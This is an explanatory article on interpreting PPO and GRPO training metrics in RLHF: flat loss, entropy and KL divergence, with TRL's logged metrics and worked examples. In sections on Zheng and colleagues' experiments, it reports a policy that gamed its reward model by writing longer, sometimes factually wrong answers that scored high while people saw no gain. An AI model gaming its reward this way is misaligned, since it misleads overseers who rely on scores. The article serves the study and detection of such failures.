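# Reading PPO training curves in RLHF: what flat loss, entropy and KL divergence say about changes in the policy

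## What a PPO run does and which numbers it logs

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model to human preferences. Engineers first fine-tune a pretrained model on example dialogues. People then compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which response they prefer. In the last stage, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, usually proximal policy optimization (PPO; Schulman et al., 2017), trains the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores higher.

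A PPO run can last thousands of updates and produce far more text than anyone will read, so engineers watch a few curves instead, usually the total loss, the model's entropy and its KL divergence from the starting model. When these flatten, people commonly call the run stable or converged. How much a flat curve establishes depends on what it measures, which depends on where the algorithm computes it.

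### One iteration

A PPO run uses four networks. The policy is the language model being trained, which defines a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The reference model is usually a frozen copy of the initial policy. The reward model assigns each finished response a single number, the score. The value model predicts, at each token of a response, how much reward is still to come. PPO updates only the policy and the value model. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) initialized the policy and the reference model from the same fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model, and the value model from the reward model.

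Each iteration begins with the trainer drawing a batch of prompts and the policy sampling a response to each. The snapshot of the policy that wrote the batch is called the rollout policy, and the trainer compares the policy with it as the policy is updated. This doesn't require a fifth network, because the trainer only has to store the probability that the snapshot gave to each token it produced. *PPO Trainer*, Hugging Face's documentation for PPO in the open-source training library TRL, gives defaults of 53 tokens per response and a sampling temperature of 0.7.

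The reward model then scores each response. A score means little by itself, because the reward model is trained on the difference between the scores of the preferred and the rejected response. Adding ten to every score would leave its training loss unchanged.

Next comes the KL penalty. For every token the trainer takes the log-probability under the policy, subtracts the log-probability under the reference model, and charges the policy for the difference. Over a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$, the reward is

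$$R(x,y) = \text{score}(x,y) - \beta \sum_t \big[\log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big]$$

where β is the KL coefficient, 0.05 by default in TRL. Zheng and colleagues give the penalty two jobs. It discourages the policy from collapsing early onto one kind of response, and it keeps the policy's text close to the kind of text on which the reward model learned to judge.

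The score arrives only at the end of a response, yet the update has to act on single tokens. The advantage bridges the gap: it estimates how much better things went after a token than the value model had predicted. At each position the trainer computes a one-step surprise, $\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V_{t+1} - V_t$, where $r_t$ is the reward at that token and $V_t$ the value model's prediction. It then adds up the later surprises with shrinking weights:

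$$A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

With λ = 0, the estimate uses only the immediate surprise, which makes it steady but dependent on an accurate value model. With λ = 1, it uses every surprise up to the end of the response, which removes that dependence but adds much more noise. TRL's defaults are γ = 1 and λ = 0.95. With these values, a surprise at the last token of a 53-token response has a weight of about 0.07 in the first token's estimate, so early tokens get most of their signal through the value model's predictions.

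Now the policy learns. PPO raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers that of tokens with a negative one, within limits. Let $\rho_t$ be the ratio of a token's probability under the current policy to its probability under the rollout policy. PPO maximises the average of

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big)$$

with ε = 0.2 in TRL. At the first gradient step every ratio is exactly 1. As the policy moves, a token with a positive advantage keeps adding to the objective until its ratio reaches 1.2, after which a further increase earns nothing. The mirror image holds at 0.8 for tokens with a negative advantage. The clip removes the incentive to go further and does not forbid it: gradients from other tokens can still carry a ratio past the limit. By default TRL makes four passes over the batch in this way.

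The value model learns at the same time, by reducing the squared gap between its predictions and the returns that followed. The optimiser minimises the total loss, which is the policy loss (the clipped objective with its sign reversed) plus a weighted value loss. Some implementations add a term that favours randomness; *S2T-RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave that term a weight of 0.005. The trainer then discards the batch, the updated policy becomes the new rollout policy, and the cycle starts again.

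### Entropy and KL divergence

Entropy measures how uncertain a distribution is. At one position in a response, with $v$ running over every token in the vocabulary, it is

$$H_t = -\sum_v \pi(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \log \pi(v \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Entropy at a given position is zero when the policy always picks the same token there, and largest when all tokens are equally likely. Token entropy is the average over positions. The unit is the nat when entropy is computed with natural logarithms.

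KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far one distribution has moved from another. For whole responses it is

$$\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The KL divergence from the reference model is the average, over responses sampled from the policy, of the log ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's. Summing over all possible responses is infeasible, so the trainer logs an estimate from the sampled batch.

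Suppose a prompt allows only the answers "yes" and "no", and the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, so its entropy is 0.69 nats. If training raises the probability of "yes" to 0.9, entropy falls to 0.33 nats and the policy's KL divergence from the reference is 0.37 nats. Raising the probability of "no" to 0.9 instead would give the same two values, because both formulas use only the probabilities and not the meanings of the words.

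### The metrics in TRL

The metrics TRL logs are a fair sample of what an engineer sees on a dashboard, although other libraries use other names. An engineer can use most of them to answer one of four questions.

| Question | Metric | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| Is the score rising? | `objective/scores` | Mean score from the reward model |
| | `objective/rlhf_reward` | Mean score after the KL penalty |
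| How large was this update? | `policy/approxkl_avg` | Approximate KL divergence between consecutive policies |
| | `policy/clipfrac_avg` | Share of policy updates that the clip cut off |
| | `val/ratio`, `val/ratio_var` | Mean and variance of the ratio between current and rollout probabilities |
| How far is the policy from the reference? | `objective/kl` | Mean KL divergence between policy and reference model |
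| | `objective/non_score_reward` | The size of the KL penalty: β times the divergence summed over a response |
| How random is the policy? | `objective/entropy` | Negative log-probability of the sampled tokens, summed over a response, before the update |
| | `policy/entropy_avg` | Entropy of the full next-token distribution, during the update |

The logged metrics also include `loss/policy_avg`, `loss/value_avg`, and a clip fraction for the value model. They do not include the total loss, which under the default settings is the policy loss plus a tenth of the value loss. The policy loss is a weaker sign of how well the policy is performing than Hugging Face's description suggests, because it is computed from advantages, which measure outcomes relative to the value model's changing predictions. The remaining metrics track speed, progress, the learning rate and the number of end-of-sequence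 tokens.

Hugging Face calls `objective/rlhf_reward` the ultimate objective and advises that it should keep going up. It is easy to misread because it is the mean score minus a divergence penalty, and it can stay flat while both change. For example, if the mean score climbs from 4 to 5 while the divergence summed over a response grows from 10 to 30 nats, the penalty grows from 0.5 to 1.5 and the reward stays at 3.5.

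The mean ratio can also miss large changes in the policy. According to the documentation, `val/ratio` should float around 1.0, and values such as 2.0 or 0.1 suggest that the updates are too drastic. Those values are a useful warning, but a value near 1 is weak evidence that the policy changed little. For any two fixed policies with the same possible tokens, the expected ratio over samples from the older one is 1, however different the two are. The variance of the ratio is a better guide to how much the policy changed.

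The two entropy metrics differ in timing and in how response length affects them. `objective/entropy` is a sum over the response, so it grows when responses get longer, even if the policy's uncertainty per token stays the same. A policy with one nat of entropy per token has an `objective/entropy` of about 30 on 30-token responses and about 50 on 50-token responses, while its `policy/entropy_avg` stays near 1.

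TRL also prints sample responses with their scores, ten times per run by default. These samples are the only part of the log that shows behaviour directly. In one documented sample, the prompt is a forum post by someone who has had a girlfriend for five years and has fallen for a friend. The summary mentions the friend but omits the girlfriend, and you can't tell this from its score of 3.92.

### Reference KL and update KL

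Two entries in the table are KL divergences, and readers often confuse them. `objective/kl` is the reference KL, which compares the policy with a model that, in the usual setup, stays fixed during the run. `policy/approxkl_avg` is the update KL, which compares the policy before and after a single update. Hugging Face warns that they are not the same.

In a healthy run, the update KL stays small throughout because the clip and a low learning rate keep each step short. The reference KL starts at zero but can grow as these steps accumulate. For example, a token whose probability rises by 20 per cent in each of ten iterations ends at about six times its original probability without its ratio ever exceeding the clip limit. The clip cannot prevent this because it compares the policy only with the version that generated the current batch. The KL penalty is meant to keep the policy near its starting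 point.

The policy can therefore still be changing when either KL curve is flat. A flat update KL means that the policy is changing at a steady rate, and a flat reference KL means that it is staying at a steady distance from where it started.

Notation also differs between sources. Zheng and colleagues write η for the weight of the reference-KL penalty and use β only in a variant of PPO that penalises the update KL, whereas TRL uses β for the reference-KL weight. *Unlocking Zero-Shot Geospatial Reasoning via Indirect Rewards* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives a clipped objective with the frozen reference model in the denominator of the ratio, where the standard algorithm uses the rollout policy. This may be only a notational slip, but taken literally, the formula describes a different algorithm, in which the clip limits total distance from the starting model.

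### PPO beside GRPO in 2026

Xu and colleagues used group relative policy optimization (GRPO) rather than PPO. GRPO is related to PPO but has no value model. The policy generates several responses to the same prompt, eight in their case, and each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average. GRPO is common in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a program that checks the answer replaces the reward model.

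Chen and colleagues still call PPO the most common optimiser for preference-based RLHF in 2026, while TRL now keeps its PPO trainer in a module named `trl.experimental`. Neither fact measures how many training runs use each method. PPO and GRPO share the clipped ratio and, in many setups, a KL penalty against a reference model, so their dashboards look much alike. Evidence from one often applies to the other, but GRPO has no value loss, and a program that checks answers fails in different ways from a learned reward model.

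### The usual inference

The usual inference is that flat training curves mean the policy has settled and is safe. Few people would defend this as a single step, but parts of it appear in print.

Xu and colleagues trained a vision-language model to identify which of five satellite images matches a street-level panorama. In their appendix on training dynamics, they report that the loss fell and then stabilised, and they take this as a sign that "the policy does not exploit spurious reward loopholes". The KL divergence fluctuated when responses reached the length limit and was steady afterwards, and they judge that the change "overall remains within a controllable range".

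The paper's claim about loopholes may well be right, but the loss curve is not the best evidence for it. The wrong satellite images came from the same city as the right one, which makes superficial cues useless, and accuracy on 5,000 held-out sets of images reached 82.4 per cent, against 19.0 per cent for the original model. The word "controllable" is harder to pin down. During the reinforcement-learning stage, the model's score on the mathematical part of MEGA-Bench, a general benchmark, rose from 0.230 to 0.284, while its score on text recognition fell from 0.405 to 0.369. Neither change can be seen in a steady KL curve. The loss would be even weaker evidence about loopholes for PPO with a reward model, because a learned score has more errors to exploit than a five-way choice with one correct answer.

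Chen and colleagues use such curves more carefully, in PPO with a reward model. Their method divides a response's score among its sentences and then among its tokens. To show that this steadies training, they summarize each run with four numbers: the average reference KL, the average step-to-step change in the PPO objective, the spread of scores within a batch, and the variance of entropy over time. They write that lower values indicate "more stable and better-controlled optimization dynamics".

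The paper's own method does worse than plain PPO on the first of these figures, with an average reference KL of 0.0084 late in training against 0.0052. Yet in comparisons judged by a larger reward model, the new method's responses won 51.1 per cent of the time and plain PPO's won 39.5 per cent, so being "better-controlled" in the sense of having a low KL did not track quality. The new method did better on the change in the objective, 0.0072 against 0.0111 in the same phase, although the reported spreads are larger than the figures.

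Zheng and colleagues, who also used PPO with a reward model, report a clear case where the inference fails. In their unmodified PPO runs, the training loss converged stably and the scores rose, but human raters and GPT-4 saw no matching improvement. The policy had learned to produce patterns of text that earned unusually high scores. The loss curve didn't show this, but response length, perplexity (how improbable the text is under the policy that generated it) and reference KL did change, so they recommend watching those instead.

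The inference combines three claims that need different evidence. One is that the optimiser is stable, meaning that updates stay moderate in size and nothing diverges. The curves are good evidence for this claim. When Chen and colleagues raised the learning rate to $10^{-5}$, the curves for two competing methods clearly showed instability, as KL climbed while the training reward dropped below zero and stayed there for much of the run.

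To show that the policy has stopped changing, you need to compare two snapshots of it taken some time apart, and no metric in TRL's list does this. The update KL covers only one update, and the reference KL measures each snapshot's distance from a third model, the reference. Even an update KL that shrinks to zero may only reflect the learning rate, which TRL lowers linearly over the run by default.

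Whether the policy's behaviour is acceptable depends on what its responses contain. Inside the training loop, only the reward model evaluates that content, and its errors are part of what is in doubt. Chen and colleagues concede that if the reward model gives high scores to undesirable responses, the steadier training their method provides may pass that preference on to the policy. Evidence that the behaviour is acceptable therefore has to come from outside the loop. To show that TRL's trainer works, Hugging Face had GPT-4o mini judge summaries from a one-billion-parameter model. It preferred the PPO version's summaries in 64.7 per cent of cases, compared with 33.0 per cent for the fine-tuned model from which training began. This comparison does test behaviour, but only on one task and with one judge.

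## What a flat total loss shows

Engineers who come to PPO from supervised learning tend to look at the loss first. In supervised fine-tuning, the loss measures how badly the model predicts a fixed set of examples, so once it stops falling, the model has probably learned most of what it will learn from them. Hugging Face's *Training FAQ* warns that the loss is less informative in reinforcement learning, where it may fluctuate while the model improves. The loss can also stay flat while the policy changes a great deal, and both behaviors follow from how PPO constructs it.

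### The terms of the loss

In its fullest form the total loss has three terms:

$$L = L_{\text{policy}} + c_v L_{\text{value}} - c_e H$$

Here $L_{\text{policy}}$ and $L_{\text{value}}$ are the policy and value losses, $H$ is the policy's entropy, and the engineer chooses the coefficients $c_v$ and $c_e$. The optimiser minimises $L$, so the entropy term has a minus sign to give a more random policy a lower loss.

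OpenAI's original PPO code uses this formula, according to *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022), which reconstructs that code in detail. The original settings give entropy a weight of 0.01 for Atari games and zero for simulated robots. TRL's list of PPO settings has no entropy coefficient, so its total loss has only two terms. Lambert also uses two terms in *Lecture 4* of his RLHF course, but he puts the typical value coefficient at 0.5 to 1.0, well above TRL's 0.1.

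The KL penalty is missing from the formula because it is part of the reward, so it affects the loss only indirectly.

### Why the policy loss stays near zero

At the first gradient step on a new batch, every ratio is 1, so the clip has no effect and the policy loss is the average advantage with its sign reversed. Many implementations first normalise the advantages by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. The original code does this within each minibatch, and Lambert does it over all the response tokens in a batch. Normalised advantages average zero, so the policy loss starts at zero whether the policy's responses score 1 or 6 on average. Even without normalisation, the loss would start near zero if the value model's predictions were right on average.

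The policy can still have something to learn when the loss is zero. Suppose a batch has two tokens, one with an advantage of +1 and the other with −1. The advantages cancel in the average, but the gradient still raises the probability of the +1 token and lowers that of the −1 token. The gradient norm is therefore a better sign of whether the policy is changing than the loss is.

A policy loss that stays flat at zero can occur with normal learning or with broken code. If the trainer makes a single pass over each batch and doesn't split it into minibatches, the ratios are always 1, as Lambert points out. The policy loss then stays at zero for the whole run, however much the policy learns. The command that Hugging Face provides for checking that its PPO trainer works uses these settings. Lambert also describes a bug that produces the same curve, in which the code uses stored log-probabilities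 where it should use current ones, so the ratio stays near 1.

When the trainer makes several passes, as TRL does by default, the loss usually dips below zero as the policy moves towards tokens with positive advantages. The clip limits the dip. A token with a positive advantage can contribute at most $1+\epsilon$ times that advantage to the objective, and a token with a negative one always costs at least $1-\epsilon$ times its size. If the advantages have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then

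$$L_{\text{policy}} \;\ge\; -\frac{1}{N}\sum_t \big(A_t + \epsilon\,|A_t|\big) \;\ge\; -\epsilon$$

because the $A_t$ sum to zero and the average of $|A_t|$ cannot exceed 1. With ε = 0.2, the policy loss cannot go below −0.2, no matter how long the run lasts or how good the policy becomes.

By the same arithmetic, a policy loss that is flat but slightly negative is evidence that the policy has not settled. With normalised advantages, the loss can be −0.02 only if the ratios differ from 1 by at least 0.02 (as a root mean square). So if the curve stays at −0.02 for a thousand updates, the policy moved on every batch.

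This assumes that the library averages over tokens. Some libraries average within each response first and then across responses, so normalised advantages may not cancel. For example, if every token in a five-token response has an advantage of 1.41 and every token in a ten-token response has an advantage of −0.71, the average over the 15 tokens is about zero. But the average of the two response averages is 0.35, so the policy loss starts at −0.35. A lasting offset of this kind reflects a correlation between response length and advantage and has little to do with the quality of the policy.

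GRPO's clipped term also starts at zero, because each response's advantage is relative to its own group, but GRPO often adds the KL penalty to the loss. When it does, the loss logged at the first step on each batch equals β times the estimated KL divergence from the reference model. A rising GRPO loss may therefore show only that the policy is moving away from the reference model. A rising PPO loss can't be read this way, because PPO applies the penalty to the reward.

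### A new objective for every batch

OpenAI's *Part 3*, a chapter on policy optimisation in its Spinning Up course, says that a policy-gradient loss "means nothing" and differs from an ordinary loss in two ways. First, the data depend on the parameters, because the latest policy has to generate them. Second, the loss does not measure performance. Its gradient points towards better performance when the data are fresh, but after the first step the loss is no longer tied to performance, and minimising it further on the same batch may make the policy worse.

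OpenAI's argument concerns the simplest policy-gradient method, which has no clip. Its loss can go to minus infinity, for instance when the optimiser keeps lowering the probability of an action with a negative weight. In PPO, lowering that probability stops reducing the loss once the ratio reaches 0.8. The clip therefore prevents the loss from falling without limit, but the loss still doesn't measure performance.

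Losses from different updates are not on the same scale, because each batch has new responses, a new rollout policy for the ratios, new predictions from the value model and a new normalisation. Comparing them is like comparing class averages on an exam that a teacher marks on a curve every year. The average always comes out the same, so it doesn't show whether this year's students know more than last year's.

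Published advice on the policy loss conflicts. Lambert's monitoring table, whose ranges he calls illustrative, lists a decreasing policy loss as healthy. *Policy Gradient Methods*, an online tutorial on rlbook.pages.dev, recommends a loss that fluctuates around zero and does not fall steadily. The tutorial's advice fits PPO with normalised advantages better. The policy loss normally falls during the passes over one batch, which may be what Lambert means. If it falls from one update to the next, the most likely reason is that each update is moving the policy further than the one before, and the clip soon stops that trend.

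### What a level value loss shows

The value loss measures the size of the advantages, information that normalisation removes from the policy loss. The value model's target for each token is its earlier prediction plus the advantage before normalisation. At the first step on a batch, the error is therefore exactly this raw advantage, and the value loss is the average squared advantage.

A flat value loss shows that the value model predicts returns about as well as before, but the returns themselves may have changed. If the average score rises from 1 to 6 and the predictions rise with it, the errors may not change. The loss can also stay above zero after the value model has learned all it can, because part of a response's score depends on text the policy hasn't written yet.

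A falling value loss is ambiguous too. According to Lambert's checklist, it should decrease, and early in a run a decrease usually means that the value model is learning. But the loss also falls if the policy starts giving similar responses to every prompt, because similar responses tend to get similar scores, which are easy to predict.

von Csefalvay (2026), in *The post-training instrument cluster*, makes a similar point about GRPO. If a model's responses become uniformly mediocre, he argues, the advantages shrink and the loss falls although the model has got worse. The argument is weaker for GRPO than it looks, since GRPO divides the advantages by their standard deviation and so restores their size unless the rewards in a group are almost identical. In PPO, where the value loss uses raw advantages, it works better. He also claims that the loss can rise as the model improves, because the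 ratios of good responses pass the clip limit. But passing the limit only stops the loss from falling further. His advice to ignore the trend of the loss is sound for other reasons, and he offers it as an argument from the formula, without an experiment.

The absolute size of the value loss is of little use for comparing runs. It is in squared units of reward, so doubling every reward would quadruple it. Lambert's code also halves the squared error, while the formula in ICLR Blog Track does not.

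### Two runs with the same total

Adding the loss terms discards most of the information in them. Suppose that early in a run the policy loss is −0.02 and the value loss is 0.30. With TRL's value coefficient of 0.1, the total is −0.02 + 0.03 = 0.01. Later, the policy loss is 0 and the value loss is 0.10, so the total is again 0.01. The total loss is flat, but the value model's typical error has dropped from about 0.55 to 0.32, and the policy, which was moving on every batch, now shows no net movement in the direction of its advantages.

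Whether the curve is flat at all depends on the coefficient:

| Value coefficient | Total early in the run | Total later |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (TRL's default) | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 (low end of Lambert's range) | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 1.0 (high end of Lambert's range) | 0.28 | 0.10 |

With a coefficient of 0.5 or 1.0, the same two moments would look like a clear improvement. An entropy term adds another way for changes to cancel. At a weight of 0.01, a drop of 1 nat in entropy raises the total loss by 0.01, and under TRL's value coefficient, a fall of 0.10 in the value loss would fully offset that rise.

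The original PPO code logs the policy loss, the value loss and the entropy separately, and does not log the total loss. Anyone who has only the total should plot the parts before drawing conclusions from it.

### What a level total rules out

A total loss that stays flat for a long stretch is still good evidence against numerical divergence, which tends to appear as an upward spike or a NaN. The loss can spike upward because the policy loss is bounded below but not above. Suppose a token has an advantage of −1 and its ratio jumps to 50. PPO always takes the more pessimistic of the clipped and unclipped values, so the clip doesn't apply and the token adds 50 to the sum before averaging.

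A flat total loss also limits how badly the value model can be failing. A rise in the value loss can stay hidden only if the policy loss falls to match it, and with normalised advantages the policy loss can fall by at most 0.2 from zero. With TRL's value-loss coefficient, that fall would offset a rise of 2.0 in the value loss, for example from 0.30 to 2.30. The two changes are unlikely to cancel over many updates, but the possible rise is large enough to justify plotting the value loss separately. Clipping the value model's predictions doesn't hide errors, because the loss uses the larger of the clipped and unclipped errors.

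Several bugs leave the loss looking normal. Lambert lists cases in which training runs but the model learns the wrong thing, such as attaching the reward to the wrong token or computing the loss on padding. The value model can learn to predict misplaced rewards as accurately as correct ones.

A plateau also doesn't show that the policy has reached its limit. Lambert, citing a 2026 paper by Beukman and colleagues, says that PPO often stalls because its loss estimates are noisy, and that only more samples fix this. The paper's title refers to a million parallel environments, a setting far from RLHF, so it's unclear how often language models stall for this reason.

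### A loss that converged while the policy got no better

The best-documented case in RLHF is still a 2023 experiment in which Zheng and colleagues saw the loss converge and the scores rise without a matching gain in human or GPT-4 evaluations. They started from a Chinese model fine-tuned on a million instructions and ran PPO on a subset of their Chinese data. The full set had 20,000 helpfulness prompts and 8,000 harmlessness prompts. They tracked the loss, the scores and how often the policy's responses beat the starting model's.

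During training, the distribution of scores moved away from its original shape and grew a long tail. Reference KL changed significantly, responses became uniformly longer, and their perplexity fell, so the policy had become more certain of the text it produced.

The reward model's errors are consistent with this. Zheng and colleagues examined the Chinese test pairs where its scores differed most from human annotators' preferences. The responses it scored higher were notably longer, and some contained invented facts. One response to a question about who the gymnast Zou Kai is gave the wrong birth date and birthplace and wrongly said he competed at the 2000 Olympics, but it scored well above the correct answer. Under such a model, a policy can raise its score by learning to write longer answers without becoming more useful.

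The loss formula may explain why the loss stayed flat despite all this. Normalisation would have kept the rise in scores from affecting the policy loss. The value model, which began as a copy of the reward model, only had to predict the inflated scores, and it could do that whether or not people agreed with them. This explanation is an inference, because Zheng and colleagues do not report the policy and value losses separately for this run.

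The experiment used only one model family, and the researchers stopped runs once they had seen enough to compare methods. It shows that the loss can converge and scores can rise even when people don't prefer the resulting policy, but not how often this happens. In their later guidance, Lambert and von Csefalvay agree that the loss is not enough to judge a policy, but they don't repeat the test on a newer model.

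The team's attempted fixes show that a short plateau can be misleading. Normalising the rewards and clipping them to a narrow range made training look stable for a while, but the other metrics kept climbing, which the researchers took as a sign that longer training would lead to the same collapse. When they compared ways of constraining the policy directly, every method made training converge, but only a penalty on entropy or on KL divergence kept it stable for long.

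## What a flat entropy curve shows

Entropy measures the policy more directly than the loss does, because the trainer computes it from the policy's probabilities, without advantages or a value model. A falling curve means that the policy is becoming more predictable. A flat curve suggests that this has stopped, but libraries log different quantities as entropy, and any of them can stay flat for several unrelated reasons.

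### Tokens, responses and answers

Token entropy is an average over positions. The entropy of the distribution over whole responses is a sum, so it also depends on their length:

$$H(\pi(\cdot \mid x)) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\Big[\sum_t H_t\Big]$$

Neither number shows whether the responses differ in content. For questions with a definite answer, researchers measure this by sampling many responses to one prompt, extracting the final answers and grouping the identical ones. If $p_j$ is the share of responses that give answer $j$, the answer entropy is

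$$H_{\text{answer}} = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j$$

*The Invisible Leash* (2025), a paper on whether RLVR can take a model beyond its original abilities, estimates answer entropy from 32 responses, counting wrong and missing answers too. If 16 responses end in "12" and 16 in "15", answer entropy is 0.69 nats, however the responses are worded. If the policy assigns probability to both "so" and "therefore" at some position, this raises token entropy there, but the choice between them adds nothing to answer entropy.

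RLHF tasks such as summarisation have no final answer to extract, so measuring the variety of responses requires deciding which ones mean the same thing.

### TRL's two entropy logs

Hugging Face describes `objective/entropy` as a token-level proxy, but as a sum over each response it estimates the entropy of whole responses.

The estimate is noisy because it uses only sampled tokens. At a position where the policy gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and "no" 0.1, the sampled token contributes 0.11 nats nine times in ten and 2.30 nats once in ten. The average is the true entropy, 0.33 nats, but individual batches vary around it. `policy/entropy_avg` uses the full distribution, so the same position always contributes 0.33 nats, but the metric is computed from a policy that has already begun to change.

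The sum in `objective/entropy` can also stay flat while the policy changes a lot. For example, it stays at 40 nats if responses double from 50 to 100 tokens while the policy's average entropy per token halves from 0.8 to 0.4 nats. This combination is realistic, since responses grew longer while their perplexity fell in the failed run that Zheng and colleagues described.

In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, Çağatan and Akgün (2025) rewarded a policy for entropy. They divided the entropy term by response length because the policy could otherwise have collected the reward simply by writing more. An engineer can also divide `objective/entropy` by response length, but has to log the length separately because TRL's list of metrics doesn't include it.

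### Why entropy usually falls

A language model computes a raw number for each possible token, the logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, start from what happens to entropy when an update changes the logits a little. If the logit of token $v$ changes by $\Delta z_v$, then to first order

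$$\Delta H \approx -\sum_v \pi(v)\,\big[\log \pi(v) + H\big]\,\Delta z_v = -\text{Cov}_{v \sim \pi}\big(\log \pi(v),\, \Delta z_v\big)$$

The second step works because the average of $\log \pi(v)$ is $-H$. Entropy falls when the update raises the logits of tokens that were already likely.

The algorithm determines which logits go up. Under natural policy gradient, the variant that Cui and colleagues carry over to PPO-like methods, each logit changes in proportion to the token's advantage $A(v)$, so with learning rate η

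$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\,\text{Cov}_{v \sim \pi}\big(\log \pi(v),\, A(v)\big)$$

If the policy that outputs "yes" with probability 0.9 earns a reward of 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", the advantages are +0.1 and −0.9, the covariance is about 0.2, and entropy falls by 0.2η. If "no" were rewarded instead, entropy would rise by the same amount. So entropy falls when the more probable tokens also earn higher rewards, which is common for a model that starts out competent.

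Cui and colleagues tested the account on Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, treating each whole response as a single choice. The covariance and the step-by-step drop in entropy followed similar curves. The covariance stayed positive throughout, so entropy kept falling. The covariance was also larger on easy prompts than on hard ones, and very few tokens accounted for most of it. At the first step, the top 0.02 per cent of tokens had an average covariance of 5.65, compared with 0.003 across all tokens.

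Later work supports this part of the paper. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), a study of six RLVR objectives and two model sizes, reports that covariance closely predicted the change in entropy between neighbouring checkpoints. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained on only some of the tokens. Entropy ended at 0.015 nats when they used only tokens with advantages of zero or more, and at 0.88 nats when they used only tokens with advantages of zero or less. Most sampled tokens already have high probability, so rewarding them concentrates the distribution and penalising them spreads it out.

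All these experiments used RLVR. The formula should carry over to PPO with a reward model, because it needs only a softmax policy and advantages from any source. It is still an approximation, because it treats each logit as independently adjustable, while a network's logits share parameters. The covariance may also not be positive for every reward model, since some may give high scores to phrasings that the fine-tuned model rarely used.

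### Entropy as a forecast of performance

The better-known claim of Cui and colleagues is that a policy trades entropy for performance in a predictable way. They trained 11 base models from four families, with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters, on maths and coding problems. They set the KL coefficient to zero and added no entropy bonus. In each run, accuracy on validation problems, $R$, followed token entropy closely:

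$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the data, but very little on the algorithm. Accuracy reaches its ceiling, $b - a$, when entropy reaches zero. With invented constants of $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.7$, accuracy would be 34 per cent at 0.6 nats, 48 per cent at 0.1 nats and 50 per cent at zero. A flat entropy curve near zero would then mean that accuracy has almost no room left to improve.

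Most of the trade of entropy for accuracy happened early in training. Of the 2,400 gradient steps, the first 200 accounted for 73 per cent of the fall in entropy and 76 per cent of the gain in accuracy. The first 800 accounted for 94 per cent of the fall in entropy and 93 per cent of the gain in accuracy.

A two-constant curve will fit many pairs of quantities that change fast and then level off together, so the good fit is weak evidence by itself. The forecasts are stronger evidence. Cui and colleagues fitted the constants on the first 36 steps and predicted the accuracy of Qwen2.5 models over the next 200 steps with an average error of 0.9 percentage points in maths and 1.2 in coding.

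They don't claim that the relation is universal, and they note that other groups saw entropy behave differently with other models or data. The relation also does not hold under their own remedy, KL-Cov, which penalises large moves on the small fraction of tokens with the highest covariance. KL-Cov kept entropy more than ten times higher than the level at which plain GRPO flattened out, yet it raised average accuracy on seven maths benchmarks from 38.6 to 40.6 per cent for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 45.8 to 52.2 per cent for a 32-billion-parameter one. Among runs with controlled entropy, they found no relation between the level of entropy and performance.

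Jin and colleagues dispute the trade more directly. They tested many ways of controlling entropy while training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and no KL penalty. Accuracy is averaged over 64 responses per question on five maths benchmarks.

| Training setup | Final token entropy (nats) | Maths accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | not reported | 20.4 |
| Plain GRPO, four updates per batch | 0.018 | 45.0 |
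| Upper clipping bound raised | 0.539 | 44.0 |
| Adaptive entropy bonus, higher threshold | 0.309 | 45.4 |
| Entropy added to the advantage | 0.017 | 45.5 |
| Weight on positive advantages tied to entropy | 0.187 | 45.7 |

The last two setups differ elevenfold in entropy but by only 0.2 points in accuracy. KL-Cov didn't help here either, at 43.5 per cent. The accuracy figures come from each run's best checkpoint and the entropy figures from its last step, so they may describe different points in training, but they show no trade-off between entropy and accuracy.

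During training, the rank correlation between entropy and accuracy also varied with the test. It was −0.89 on a coding benchmark, 0.42 on one set of competition maths problems and 0.63 on a test of instruction following. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* likewise concludes that overall token entropy does not consistently rank models by reasoning performance.

Cui and colleagues' formula describes runs without any restraint on entropy, whereas Jin and colleagues mostly studied runs with one, so the two positions conflict less than they seem to. PPO for RLHF normally includes a KL penalty, which restrains entropy, so its users have little reason to estimate a performance ceiling from the entropy curve.

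### What holds entropy level

An entropy curve close to zero levels off because the policy has little entropy left to lose. Jin and colleagues found that this happens sooner in plain GRPO with more updates per batch. Final entropy was 0.118 nats with one update and 0.018 with four. Narrow training data had a similar effect. Entropy ended at 0.024 nats with 616 similar problems, compared with 0.118 with about 17,000 problems, although accuracy was about the same.

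An entropy bonus can stop the fall in entropy much earlier, but its coefficient is hard to set. In Cui and colleagues' experiments, 0.001 had little effect, 0.01 made entropy explode, and 0.005 held it steady but didn't improve accuracy. Jin and colleagues instead used a bonus that switches on only when entropy drops below a threshold and grows while entropy stays there. Entropy first dropped sharply, then climbed back and hovered around the threshold. A plateau like this mainly shows that the adaptive bonus is working.

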